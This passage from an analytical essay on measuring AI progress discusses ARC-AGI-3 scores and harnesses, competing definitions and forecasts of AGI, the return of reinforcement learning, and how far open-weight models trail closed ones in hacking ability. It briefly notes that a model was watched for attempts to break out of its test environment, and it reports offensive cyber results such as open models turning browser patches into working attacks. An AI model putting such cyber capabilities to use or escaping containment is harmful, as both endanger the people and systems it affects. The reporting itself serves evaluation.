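| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
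| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with memory at its lowest effort setting scored 34 points higher than Astra without memory at its highest. Runs with memory also cost less at every setting, presumably because the model did not have to keep rediscovering how each game worked. Still, all twelve of Astra's runs cost more than $10,000, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than that to run, according to a note on it. Human testers cost about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

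Astra's Standard score of 62.7% was measured under the same minimal conditions as Sol's 7.8%, so the two can be compared directly. The 99.9% is an estimate of what Astra can do with the memory features its provider designed for it. Many reports, including TNW's, compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% and so credited the model with a gain that came partly from the harness. The Standard score is the right figure for plotting progress over time, but the 99.9% is the right one for judging what a deployed system can do, because developers sell these models with their memory features switched on.

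A harness can raise a model's score by supplying knowledge of particular games. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they did not. In Chollet's terms, the builders had added to P, the prior knowledge, for one game only. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a harness into which ARC Prize put as much human insight as it could. That harness reached 95.3% on the public games in April, when the leading models were still below 1% in official tests. The Provider Adapter contains no such knowledge but lets the model keep what it learned by playing, as any human player does, so 99.9% seems a fair measure of Astra's ability to learn these games. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks that a future general intelligence should also be able to solve them on the Standard harness.

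### Does fast learning give early warning?

Testing a system against a list of known skills can reveal only the abilities someone thought to include. A system that works out an unfamiliar game in a few dozen moves might also work out unfamiliar software or an unfamiliar laboratory procedure that nobody put on the list. This is the best reason to weigh learning efficiency when choosing what to examine.

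ARC Prize says that its tests have repeatedly identified turning points in AI progress. According to TBPN Digest (2026), its co-founder Mike Knoop says the first version went unbeaten for five years until reasoning models arrived, and the second was beaten in late 2025, when models became good at working as programming agents. He argues that the benchmarks reveal missing abilities before those abilities are economically useful. But by his account, scores rose when the new abilities appeared, so a rise is a good sign that something has changed but not an advance warning. Two episodes are also a small sample, and Knoop has an interest in the result.

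Low scores on ARC-AGI-3 could badly understate a model's overall abilities. In July, when Sol's score was 7.8%, OpenAI credited the same model with solving the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and with finishing a Pokémon game. The harness accounted for some of the gap between the score and these results, but the rest suggests that a model can be weak at exploring unfamiliar games and very strong elsewhere.

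High scores are also hard to interpret. ARC Prize presented each version as a test of what current models lacked. Models took about five years to score well on ARC-AGI-1, but scores rose from under 5% to 90% in 14 months on ARC-AGI-2 and from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months on ARC-AGI-3. The models may have acquired the missing abilities one after another, or the tests may have required something narrower than their designers thought. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that defining intelligence so closely around one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for those puzzles.

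Developers may also be producing the skill through practice in training. The benchmark limits what a system sees during a game but not what it saw in training, and Chollet's formula would count relevant practice as experience too. Suspicion is most warranted for Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. Anthropic has not explained the jump in the model's score, which ARC Prize attributes to better reasoning. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares the jump with results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On Witness, Opus 5 improved much less on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unusual way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data from the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic used. One private benchmark is weak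 evidence, but it is a reason not to attribute the whole jump to better general learning ability.

Systems can also make up for inefficiency by spending more money. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on all three versions, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, measured by cost. A model may also produce a correct grid without having learned the rule in a form it can reuse. *PotARCin* (2026) uses the nearly solved ARC-AGI-1 to test whether a model can apply an inferred rule to closely related tasks.

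Some of these objections apply less to Astra's result than to Opus 5's. With its memory intact, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more action-efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games, and now says this was wrong for frontier models. Once these models understand a game, they usually play it about as efficiently as people do. However, ARC Prize does not call Astra a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and they don't cover the full range of human abilities.

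For a forecaster, the speed of the rise was more informative than any single score. In July, Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that Sol had scored about 20 times as much as GPT-5.5 had three months earlier, and that scores would reach the benchmark's ceiling by the end of the year if the trend continued. Astra reached the ceiling in September on one harness but was well short of it on the other. Extrapolating from so few points was risky, but it was more accurate than assuming that a task hard for AI in March would stay hard. The rise is also a reason to shorten any estimate of how long a newly discovered weakness will last. ARC-AGI-3 can't provide much more evidence of this kind, because a benchmark near its ceiling no longer separates better models from worse ones. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves.

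The score is a poor guide to present hazards. It doesn't measure a system's knowledge of weapons or computer networks, its tools, or who can use it. OpenAI's classification of Astra as a critical cybersecurity risk concerns abilities that no puzzle score would reveal. How a model plays can be more useful. In a separate test that let Astra run its own code, it wrote a maze solver, added programs for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. ARC Prize saw no sign that it tried to break out of the closed environment.

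A system's ARC-AGI score can be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Case and Danger's own program, AlexNot, contains no neural network and searches for short programs that fit the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.000035 per puzzle. The best general models of May 2025 scored below 5% on a different set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, yet they could write software and answer questions about chemistry, which AlexNot cannot do.

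## Levels of AGI: human breadth as the yardstick

ARC-AGI measures how quickly a system learns the rules of small puzzles and games, but not how much of the range of human tasks it can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is usually defined by that range, as AI that is at least as capable as a human at most tasks. This definition doesn't specify which tasks, which humans or how to combine the results, and researchers have made different choices.

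### A grid of performance and generality

Google DeepMind's influential Levels of AGI scheme (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, *Position*) grades performance and generality separately and combines them in a grid.

The rows compare a system's performance with that of people. An "Emerging" system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" system the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The two columns separate narrow systems, which do a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, from general ones, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

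Morris and colleagues rate the Go-playing program AlphaGo as Virtuoso Narrow AI and the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert Narrow AI. They rate the 2023 version of ChatGPT as only "Emerging AGI", because a general system's rating depends on how well it does most tasks, not its best ones. They judged ChatGPT to be Competent at short essays and simple programs, but Emerging at most other things, such as mathematics and getting facts right. They wrote that no public system had reached Competent AGI, the level closest to many earlier ideas of AGI, and that reaching it might bring rapid social change.

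Those placements are three years old, and language models have since become very good at mathematics. It is hard to settle whether any has reached Competent AGI, because the grid was published without a standard list of tasks. Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate for this reason.

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question rather than all adults. Suppose a model translates Latin better than 95% of all adults, most of whom know no Latin, but worse than most Latinists. It ranks below Competent, though it would rank as Expert if the percentiles covered all adults.

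Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a scale separate from the grid. This makes sense because a developer can run a very capable model as a tool that waits for instructions, or let a mediocre one act on its own. Import AI (2023), a newsletter, notes that the scheme places large risks, such as misalignment (AI pursuing aims that people did not intend) and concentration of power, at the top level of this scale, "AI as an Agent". A system's position in the grid therefore doesn't indicate how dangerous it is.

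### Degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, argue that two columns are too coarse, because generality comes in degrees and anyone forecasting a system's impact needs to know how general it is. Their generality scale, one of four scales they use to profile AI agents, has six levels. The table shows where they place four systems.

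| Level | What the system can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| G.0 | No task in any domain | |
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | A set of closely related tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| G.3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| G.4 | Tasks in most domains of human thought | |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | |

The scale puts AlphaGo and a self-driving car at different levels, whereas Morris and colleagues' definition would put them in the same column. It is less helpful for language models. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet share a level, although Claude could operate a web browser and handle much more complicated requests. G.3 covers a huge range, from a system that can do a few kinds of task to one that can do almost half of everything. The levels also refer to "mastery", but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't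 set a standard for it, so two people could reasonably put the same model at different levels.

Both schemes mostly measure breadth, since they count tasks a system already does well. Generality in the stricter sense concerns unfamiliar tasks, and the grid covers it only by requiring that general systems can learn new skills.

### Ten domains and one score

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues replaced levels with a percentage. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose the abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists built from a century of test results and that underlies most modern intelligence tests. They took ten domains from it, left out physical skills, and gave each domain 10% of the total. A system that passes every test scores 100%, which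 counts as AGI.

The tests are descriptions of tasks that anyone can try on a model by hand, not a fixed set of questions. A working memory test, for example, might require a model to keep a short list of numbers up to date through a series of changes. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 a total of 27% and GPT-5 57%. The table rescales each domain so that 100 is full marks.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
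|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 40 | 40 |
| Vision | 0 | 40 |
| Hearing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| **Mean** | **27** | **57** |

Reasoning, mathematics, hearing and vision account for 23 of the 30 points gained. Both models scored zero at storing long-term memories, which includes applying a user's corrections later or recalling the gist of a story. Scores did not improve on retrieval, where the tests penalise invented facts.

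The published table stops at GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its ten-domain scores for a frontier model from Hendrycks and colleagues. The 57% therefore describes a model more than a year old, and today's best models would probably score higher, at least in the domains that were already improving.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind have since proposed a different list. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). They would test models on private tasks and compare the results with those of a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They say earlier efforts, including that of Hendrycks and colleagues, lack robust human comparisons and don't cover all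 of human cognition. But the profiles they present are of hypothetical systems, because good tests for several of the faculties don't exist yet.

They also recommend testing the whole system, with its built-in tools, instead of trying to isolate the model. They acknowledge that this has an awkward result, also seen in the dispute over ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, because the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it. GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories might rise if a developer attached a good note-keeping system, even if the model itself didn't change.

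### How to combine uneven scores

A mean lets strengths make up for weaknesses, and combining the same scores differently can reverse a ranking. We can illustrate this by comparing GPT-5's profile with that of a hypothetical System B, which scores 70 in six domains and 30 in the other four.

| Measure | GPT-5 | System B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57 | 54 | GPT-5 |
| Lowest domain | 0 | 30 | System B |
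| Domains passed, pass mark 70 | 4 | 6 | System B |
| Domains passed, pass mark 80 | 3 | 0 | GPT-5 |

GPT-5 has the higher mean because of its excellent reading and mathematics, but System B's lowest score is higher because it has no zeros. Which system passes more domains depends on the pass mark. The division into domains also affects the result. Hendrycks and colleagues split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, so it counts twice. If they had combined the two and averaged over nine domains, GPT-5 would have scored 61% with the same abilities.

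*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that the arithmetic mean of domain scores is the wrong measure because abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, so a serious gap in one ability limits the whole system. Fourati calculates a series of averages that penalize weak domains progressively more, then averages those. By this measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%.

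Fourati's objection to the mean is sound, but the 24% figure is not very reliable. One of his averages is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. A single zero makes the product zero, so he replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, and the result depends on which number he picks. He reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. Counting the model's memory score as 1% instead of nearly zero would have given about 39%. He also points out that 24% is close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on ARC-AGI-2, but this could easily be a coincidence.

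The best way to combine the scores depends on the question being asked. The lowest score is informative if a job requires every ability, as running a company might. For present hazards, the highest scores may matter more, since a model that is bad at recognising rhythms can still help with a cyberattack. No single total can serve both purposes, but publishing all the scores avoids having to choose. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that developers document the mixture of levels at which a model performs.

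### Do abilities rise together?

The choice of average would matter much less if abilities rose together, because a model that was ahead in one domain would usually be ahead in the rest. Psychologists find roughly this pattern in people. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and a single statistical factor, known as *g* or general intelligence, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences in scores.

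In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for such a factor in language models, using published scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks. Only 19 of the models had results on all five of his core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. Among those 19, one factor accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Krakauer also cites an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, in which one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation across 591 models and 12 benchmarks.

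Part of that 90% comes from models improving over time. Later models beat early ones on almost every benchmark, so scores on any two benchmarks will usually correlate even if they test unrelated skills. When Krakauer subtracted the average improvement over time from each benchmark, the figure fell to 77%, which is still high. Companies also train on much the same internet text and aim for good results on the same well-known benchmarks, and either practice could make scores rise together.

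The factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from the year to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a change. When he analysed the models from all periods together, the factor still accounted for over 90% of the variation on the same benchmarks.

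The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on the same pattern. Epoch AI gives each model one capability number and each benchmark a difficulty, chosen so that together they fit the known scores as well as possible. It can then compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) report scores of 125.8 for GPT-4, 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra. The index is useful for tracking overall progress, but the calculation assumes that a single scale describes all the models. A steady rise in the index can't show that this assumption is right.

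A strong general factor can exist alongside very uneven abilities. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30 on memory and 70, 80 and 90 on mathematics. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, yet every model is far worse at memory than at mathematics. The correlation compares models with one another, while the ten-domain profile compares them with people. Krakauer's core benchmarks also leave out hearing and long-term memory storage. His results give some reason to expect that a jump in mathematics will come with a jump in programming, but not that gaps relative to humans will close.

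### Is human breadth the right threshold?

The best argument for watching generality is that nobody can list everything people will do with a general system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect specialised agents to cause serious problems in their own fields but rarely in several at once. A general-purpose agent can carry a fault from one sector to another, or behave unexpectedly in a setting its developers never considered.

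When a machine takes over one task, the people who did it can usually move to tasks the machine can't do, but a system with the full range of human abilities could take over those tasks too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe this link between generality and the replacement of workers as a hypothesis. The ten-domain score is of little help in testing it. Hendrycks and colleagues say the score measures cognitive abilities and does not directly predict automation.

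However, human level may be only a proxy for the thresholds that matter, such as the ability to speed up AI research, transform the economy or seize power. A system might reach any of these while still well below human level at something else. Chess programs beat the best grandmasters by searching through far more moves, though their intuition was probably still poorer. Go programs that could defeat champions had a weakness that an intermediate player could exploit once someone had found it. In both cases, a list of skills human experts use would have been a bad guide to when the machine would win.

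If AI does 80% of the work on a research project in almost no time and people do the remaining 20% at their usual speed, the project goes up to five times as fast. A fivefold acceleration of AI research would be extremely important, and it would happen while AI was still unable to do a researcher's whole job.

Human level also becomes a worse proxy for dangerous thresholds as systems approach it. When AI was far below human level at nearly everything, it was safe to infer that the dangerous thresholds were a long way off too. A system near human level is likely to be far better than people at some things, about equal at others and much worse at the rest, so whether it has crossed a particular threshold depends on which abilities are in which group. A weakness is reassuring only if the harm requires the missing ability. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, but that would be little comfort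 if an attacker could supply the missing information in each request.

Human breadth is still useful as an outer limit. A system that matched people at every cognitive task could presumably do most of the work of AI research, so it would have crossed at least some of these thresholds. "Human level" is also easy to explain to people who don't follow the field, and any list of specific thresholds may omit the important one. But evaluators who wait for human breadth before examining a system closely will probably start too late.

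### Forecasts depend on the definition

Forecasts of "AGI" often refer to different things. Metaculus, a website that combines many forecasters' predictions, has two AGI questions. In July 2026, its question list showed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The second, stricter question also includes a robotics test, which neither the ten-domain score nor Levels of AGI requires.

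The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. Its median expert expected AGI in 2050, and its median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of prediction, expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The institute's definition requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, so failure in one is enough to delay AGI. The two organisations asked different people, though, so the definitions may explain only part of the gap.

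A 2023 survey gives a cleaner comparison because it put two definitions to the same group of AI researchers. Its results are cited in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026). The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two definitions that many readers would take to mean much the same thing. The first date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey, and the second was 48 years earlier. Sarma and colleagues add that rewording a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

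Whether AGI has already arrived also depends on the definition. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones considers the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he finds that only a definition based on performance supports the claim. Levels of AGI, the ten-domain score and Chollet's definition do not, and economic definitions leave the question open without evidence that AI is replacing workers. He did all the scoring himself, but the disagreement is easy to see in GPT-5, which got full marks for mathematics and zero for storing memories.

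People disagree about the timing of AGI as well as its definition. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still differ widely on timing. They recommend that planners choose observable events that would make them reconsider, such as an AI system finishing a several-week software project on its own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Planners can watch for either event without agreeing on what AGI means.

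## Reinforcement learning and open-weight models: does newness matter?

Definitions of AGI don't depend on a system's age, but people choosing what to examine often start with age because it is an easy way to shorten a long list. In the 2020 exchange about GPT-2, George accepted that old ideas can return but expected the development with the most potential to be a newer one. Reinforcement learning is a good test of that view because it is decades older than the reasoning models it is now used to train.

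### How reinforcement learning returned

In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a draughts program that improved by playing. It compared its rating of a position with the rating it got by looking a few moves ahead, and adjusted the first towards the second. In 1988 Richard Sutton developed this idea into a general method called temporal-difference learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

V(s) is the program's estimate of the reward that will follow from situation s. After one step, the program is in situation s′ and has received reward r. The factor γ discounts later rewards, and α controls how far each step moves the estimate. Suppose a backgammon program estimates its chance of winning at 0.50, and one move later at 0.70. With no reward yet, γ = 1 and α = 0.1, the program raises the first estimate to 0.52, so it learns before the game ends.

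Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in 1989. It estimates the value of each action in each situation, and updates each estimate as if the program will next take the action it rates highest, even if it actually takes another. A program can therefore learn good behaviour while acting partly at random. Q-learning and Sutton's method both contributed core ideas, but in their simplest form they store at least one number for every situation, and backgammon has far too many situations for that.

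Most later advances came from combining ideas like these or using them at greater scale. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM replaced the stored numbers with a neural network and trained it by temporal differences on games it played against itself. His program, TD-Gammon, played backgammon nearly as well as the best humans, but similar attempts at other games mostly disappointed for about twenty years. In 2013 DeepMind combined Q-learning with an image-recognition network to learn Atari games from the screen. The 2015 version learned 49 games, with a separately trained copy for each. DeepMind stabilized the training by replaying stored experience, a technique from the early 1990s. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, added human game records and a search through possible moves. A year later AlphaZero dropped the human records.

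All these programs had a score to maximise, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip was better. A second network learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach the robot a backflip. Others had trained programs on human feedback before, but the new method needed much less of it. OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3 and reported in 2022 that people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original with 175 billion. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way.

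OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, a reasoning model released in preview in September 2024, but disclosed few details. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights and training method of its own reasoning model, R1. In DeepSeek's simplest experiment, the model wrote several answers to each mathematics or programming problem, and a program checked them. Training then made the model more likely to produce answers that scored above the group's average. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 point, the average is 0.25, so the right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. The model's score on a competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 71%.

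Making rewarded actions more probable was an old idea, with a well-known version from 1992, but starting from a model that had already learned from a large part of the internet was new. This kind of training works only if the model sometimes succeeds, and a network with random parameters would almost never write a correct solution. A pretrained model solves some of the problems, so there are correct solutions to reward.

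Anyone who ruled out reinforcement learning as a safety concern in 2020 because of its age would have missed a main ingredient of o1. It is more useful to ask what held an old technique back and whether that has changed. This doesn't justify watching every old technique, since most abandoned ideas have not returned and reinforcement learning is famous partly because it did. Closeness to the frontier would have been a much easier filter to apply, because o1 was plainly among the best models when it appeared.

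### What became of architecture search

Neural architecture search was one of the methods George wanted someone to compare with GPT-2. In this method, a program designs the network by picking a design from a menu of parts, training it briefly, scoring it, and using the score to choose the next design. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google drew attention to the method in 2016 with a version that used reinforcement learning to propose designs and ran on 800 graphics processors at once. By 2018 other researchers had cut the computation required about a thousandfold by letting candidate designs share trained parameters. In 2019 EfficientNet, a network whose basic design came from such a search, set a record in image classification despite being much smaller than its rivals. So in January 2020 it was reasonable to think architecture search was more promising than GPT-2.

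There was already some evidence against it. In 2019, Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking designs at random from the same menu worked about as well as leading search methods. People had written the menus, which probably accounted for much of the methods' success. Architecture search has since been modestly useful, for example for designing networks that run on phones, and Nvidia has used it to make trained language models cheaper to run. But people designed the transformer by hand, and no search has produced a replacement for it.

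One reason may be that searches usually test candidates at small scale to save money. A design that outperforms others only in large training runs would look unremarkable in such a test.

### Gains that depend on scale

Research on algorithmic progress suggests that this has happened with the most important designs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated from hundreds of past models that better methods cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

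In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by removing innovations from a small transformer one at a time and measuring how much more computation it then needed. Most of the innovations had cut the computation needed by less than half. Combined with the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one piece at a time, they gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous estimates for innovations they did not test, the researchers found a total gain of less than 100-fold at small scale.

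They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to 2023 training budgets gives the transformer an advantage of about 352 times. A better balance between model size and training data, which DeepMind worked out in 2022, contributes a further factor of 3.7, and the other changes contribute 2.6. Multiplied together, these give a gain of roughly 3,400 times. The transformer and the better balance account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the factors multiply.

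If this is right, a technique can become more valuable as it ages. Training budgets for notable models have grown about fourfold a year, so the transformer's advantage over the LSTM has kept growing without any new invention. The measured rate of progress also depends on the architecture used as the baseline. In Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, transformers that use only part of the network for each piece of text improve in efficiency by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs as budgets grow. They stay about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so the rate measured against that baseline is zero.

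The same finding also makes important techniques harder to spot early. Judging methods by training time on a simple task, as George proposes, could have missed the transformer's main advantage. An evaluator would do better to test a new method at several sizes and see whether its lead grows.

The figure of 352 is uncertain, however. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and everything beyond that is extrapolation. *Algorithmic progress in language models* considered gains that grow with scale and judged them negligible, though it relied on past results rather than controlled experiments. The two totals also differ by a factor of about 6.5, which better training data might explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another reading of the pattern, that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were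 building large models. On that view, better methods for small models might exist, but few people have looked for them.

Gundlach and colleagues also stop at 2023 and leave out reinforcement learning. They cite an estimate that reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to 10 times more pre-training computation, at a much higher cost per answer. So the return of reinforcement learning adds to the gains they counted.

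### Old models stay in use

A developer can withdraw a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's own service, but cannot withdraw an open-weight one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards, pass on copies and run the model where nobody can monitor it.

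People can also improve an open-weight model after its release. When DeepSeek published R1, it also fine-tuned six existing open models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-2, scored 28.9% on the competition mathematics exam, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 9.3%. The release date of an open model is therefore a poor guide to what people can do with it now. Laws that define the frontier relative to the best existing models have a related weakness, because an open model can stop meeting the definition while people make copies of it more capable.

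Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index. It compared the 8 points with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The two measures can differ because a sudden jump by a closed model widens the gap in points immediately, while the lag in months grows only as time passes without an open model catching up.

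AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. On short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a closed model released just under seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

If a closed model first shows an ability in April and the lag is four to seven months, open models should have it between August and November. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that it could not use its lag estimate to predict whether open models would repeat them.

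The open models released that summer apparently did not match them on schedule. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August, level with the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier, which would be January or February counting from its release. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw GLM-5.3 complete 3 of 13 simulated attacks, a record for an open model but behind the leading closed ones. British and American government testers found another open model, Kimi K3, far behind the leading American models at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

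The lag also varies for other reasons. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. R1 appeared only four months after o1-preview, though it did not fully catch up. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If the same correction applied to Epoch AI's four-month figure, the true lag would be closer to eight months.

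Developers may also stop publishing the weights of their most capable models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest Qwen model and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' offensive abilities. China's commerce ministry had proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure. Secret training methods could also slow catch-up, but *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that cheaper models would still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared across the field.

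A model well behind the frontier can still do harm. When Firefox's developers fix a flaw in the browser, the corrected code is often public before users receive the update, and an attacker can study it to learn what the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Attackers already use open models. Ding and Anderson cite researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, who said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

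### Does harm follow invention or adoption?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects on society depend on adoption much more than on invention. A new method has to become a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. Each step takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories gained little productivity from electric power for decades, until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work around it.

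Adoption can also make an old and simple system harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a tool that the medical-records company Epic supplied to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals relied on the tool, but it missed about two-thirds of cases. Someone looking for new or general systems would have ignored it, because it used an old statistical technique and did only one thing.

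R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for economically valuable work. By contrast, they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that companies pay for. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but a forecaster who judged R1's economic effect by the attention it received would have expected too much too soon.

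The argument applies less well to attacks. A criminal group doesn't need to retrain a workforce or satisfy a regulator before using a new model, and a few users can do a lot of damage. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes a critic of open release, Papadatos, who says that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Slow adoption is a reason to start early on defence, because hospitals and companies need time to replace old systems.

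That time has to come from watching the newest models. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. AISI had not planted a route in. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model in July, never succeeded. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would do it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Even experts would have got the wrong answer by testing slightly older models and extrapolating.

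The test was easier than an attack on a well-defended company, so the result is limited evidence about real networks. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main caveats: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. These caveats matter less for the comparison with Sol, provided Sol had the same advantages.

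OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. If open models trail by four to seven months, they would match its hacking ability between January and April 2027. AISI published its result almost three months after the release began, which left defenders one to four months before then. If the testers had waited until criminals were widely using such a model, defenders would have had no warning.

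## The EU AI Act: generality and the frontier as legal tests

A testing body such as AISI can pick models as they appear, but a law has to describe in advance which models it covers. To do this for general-purpose models, the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses versions of two of the four criteria, generality and closeness to the frontier.

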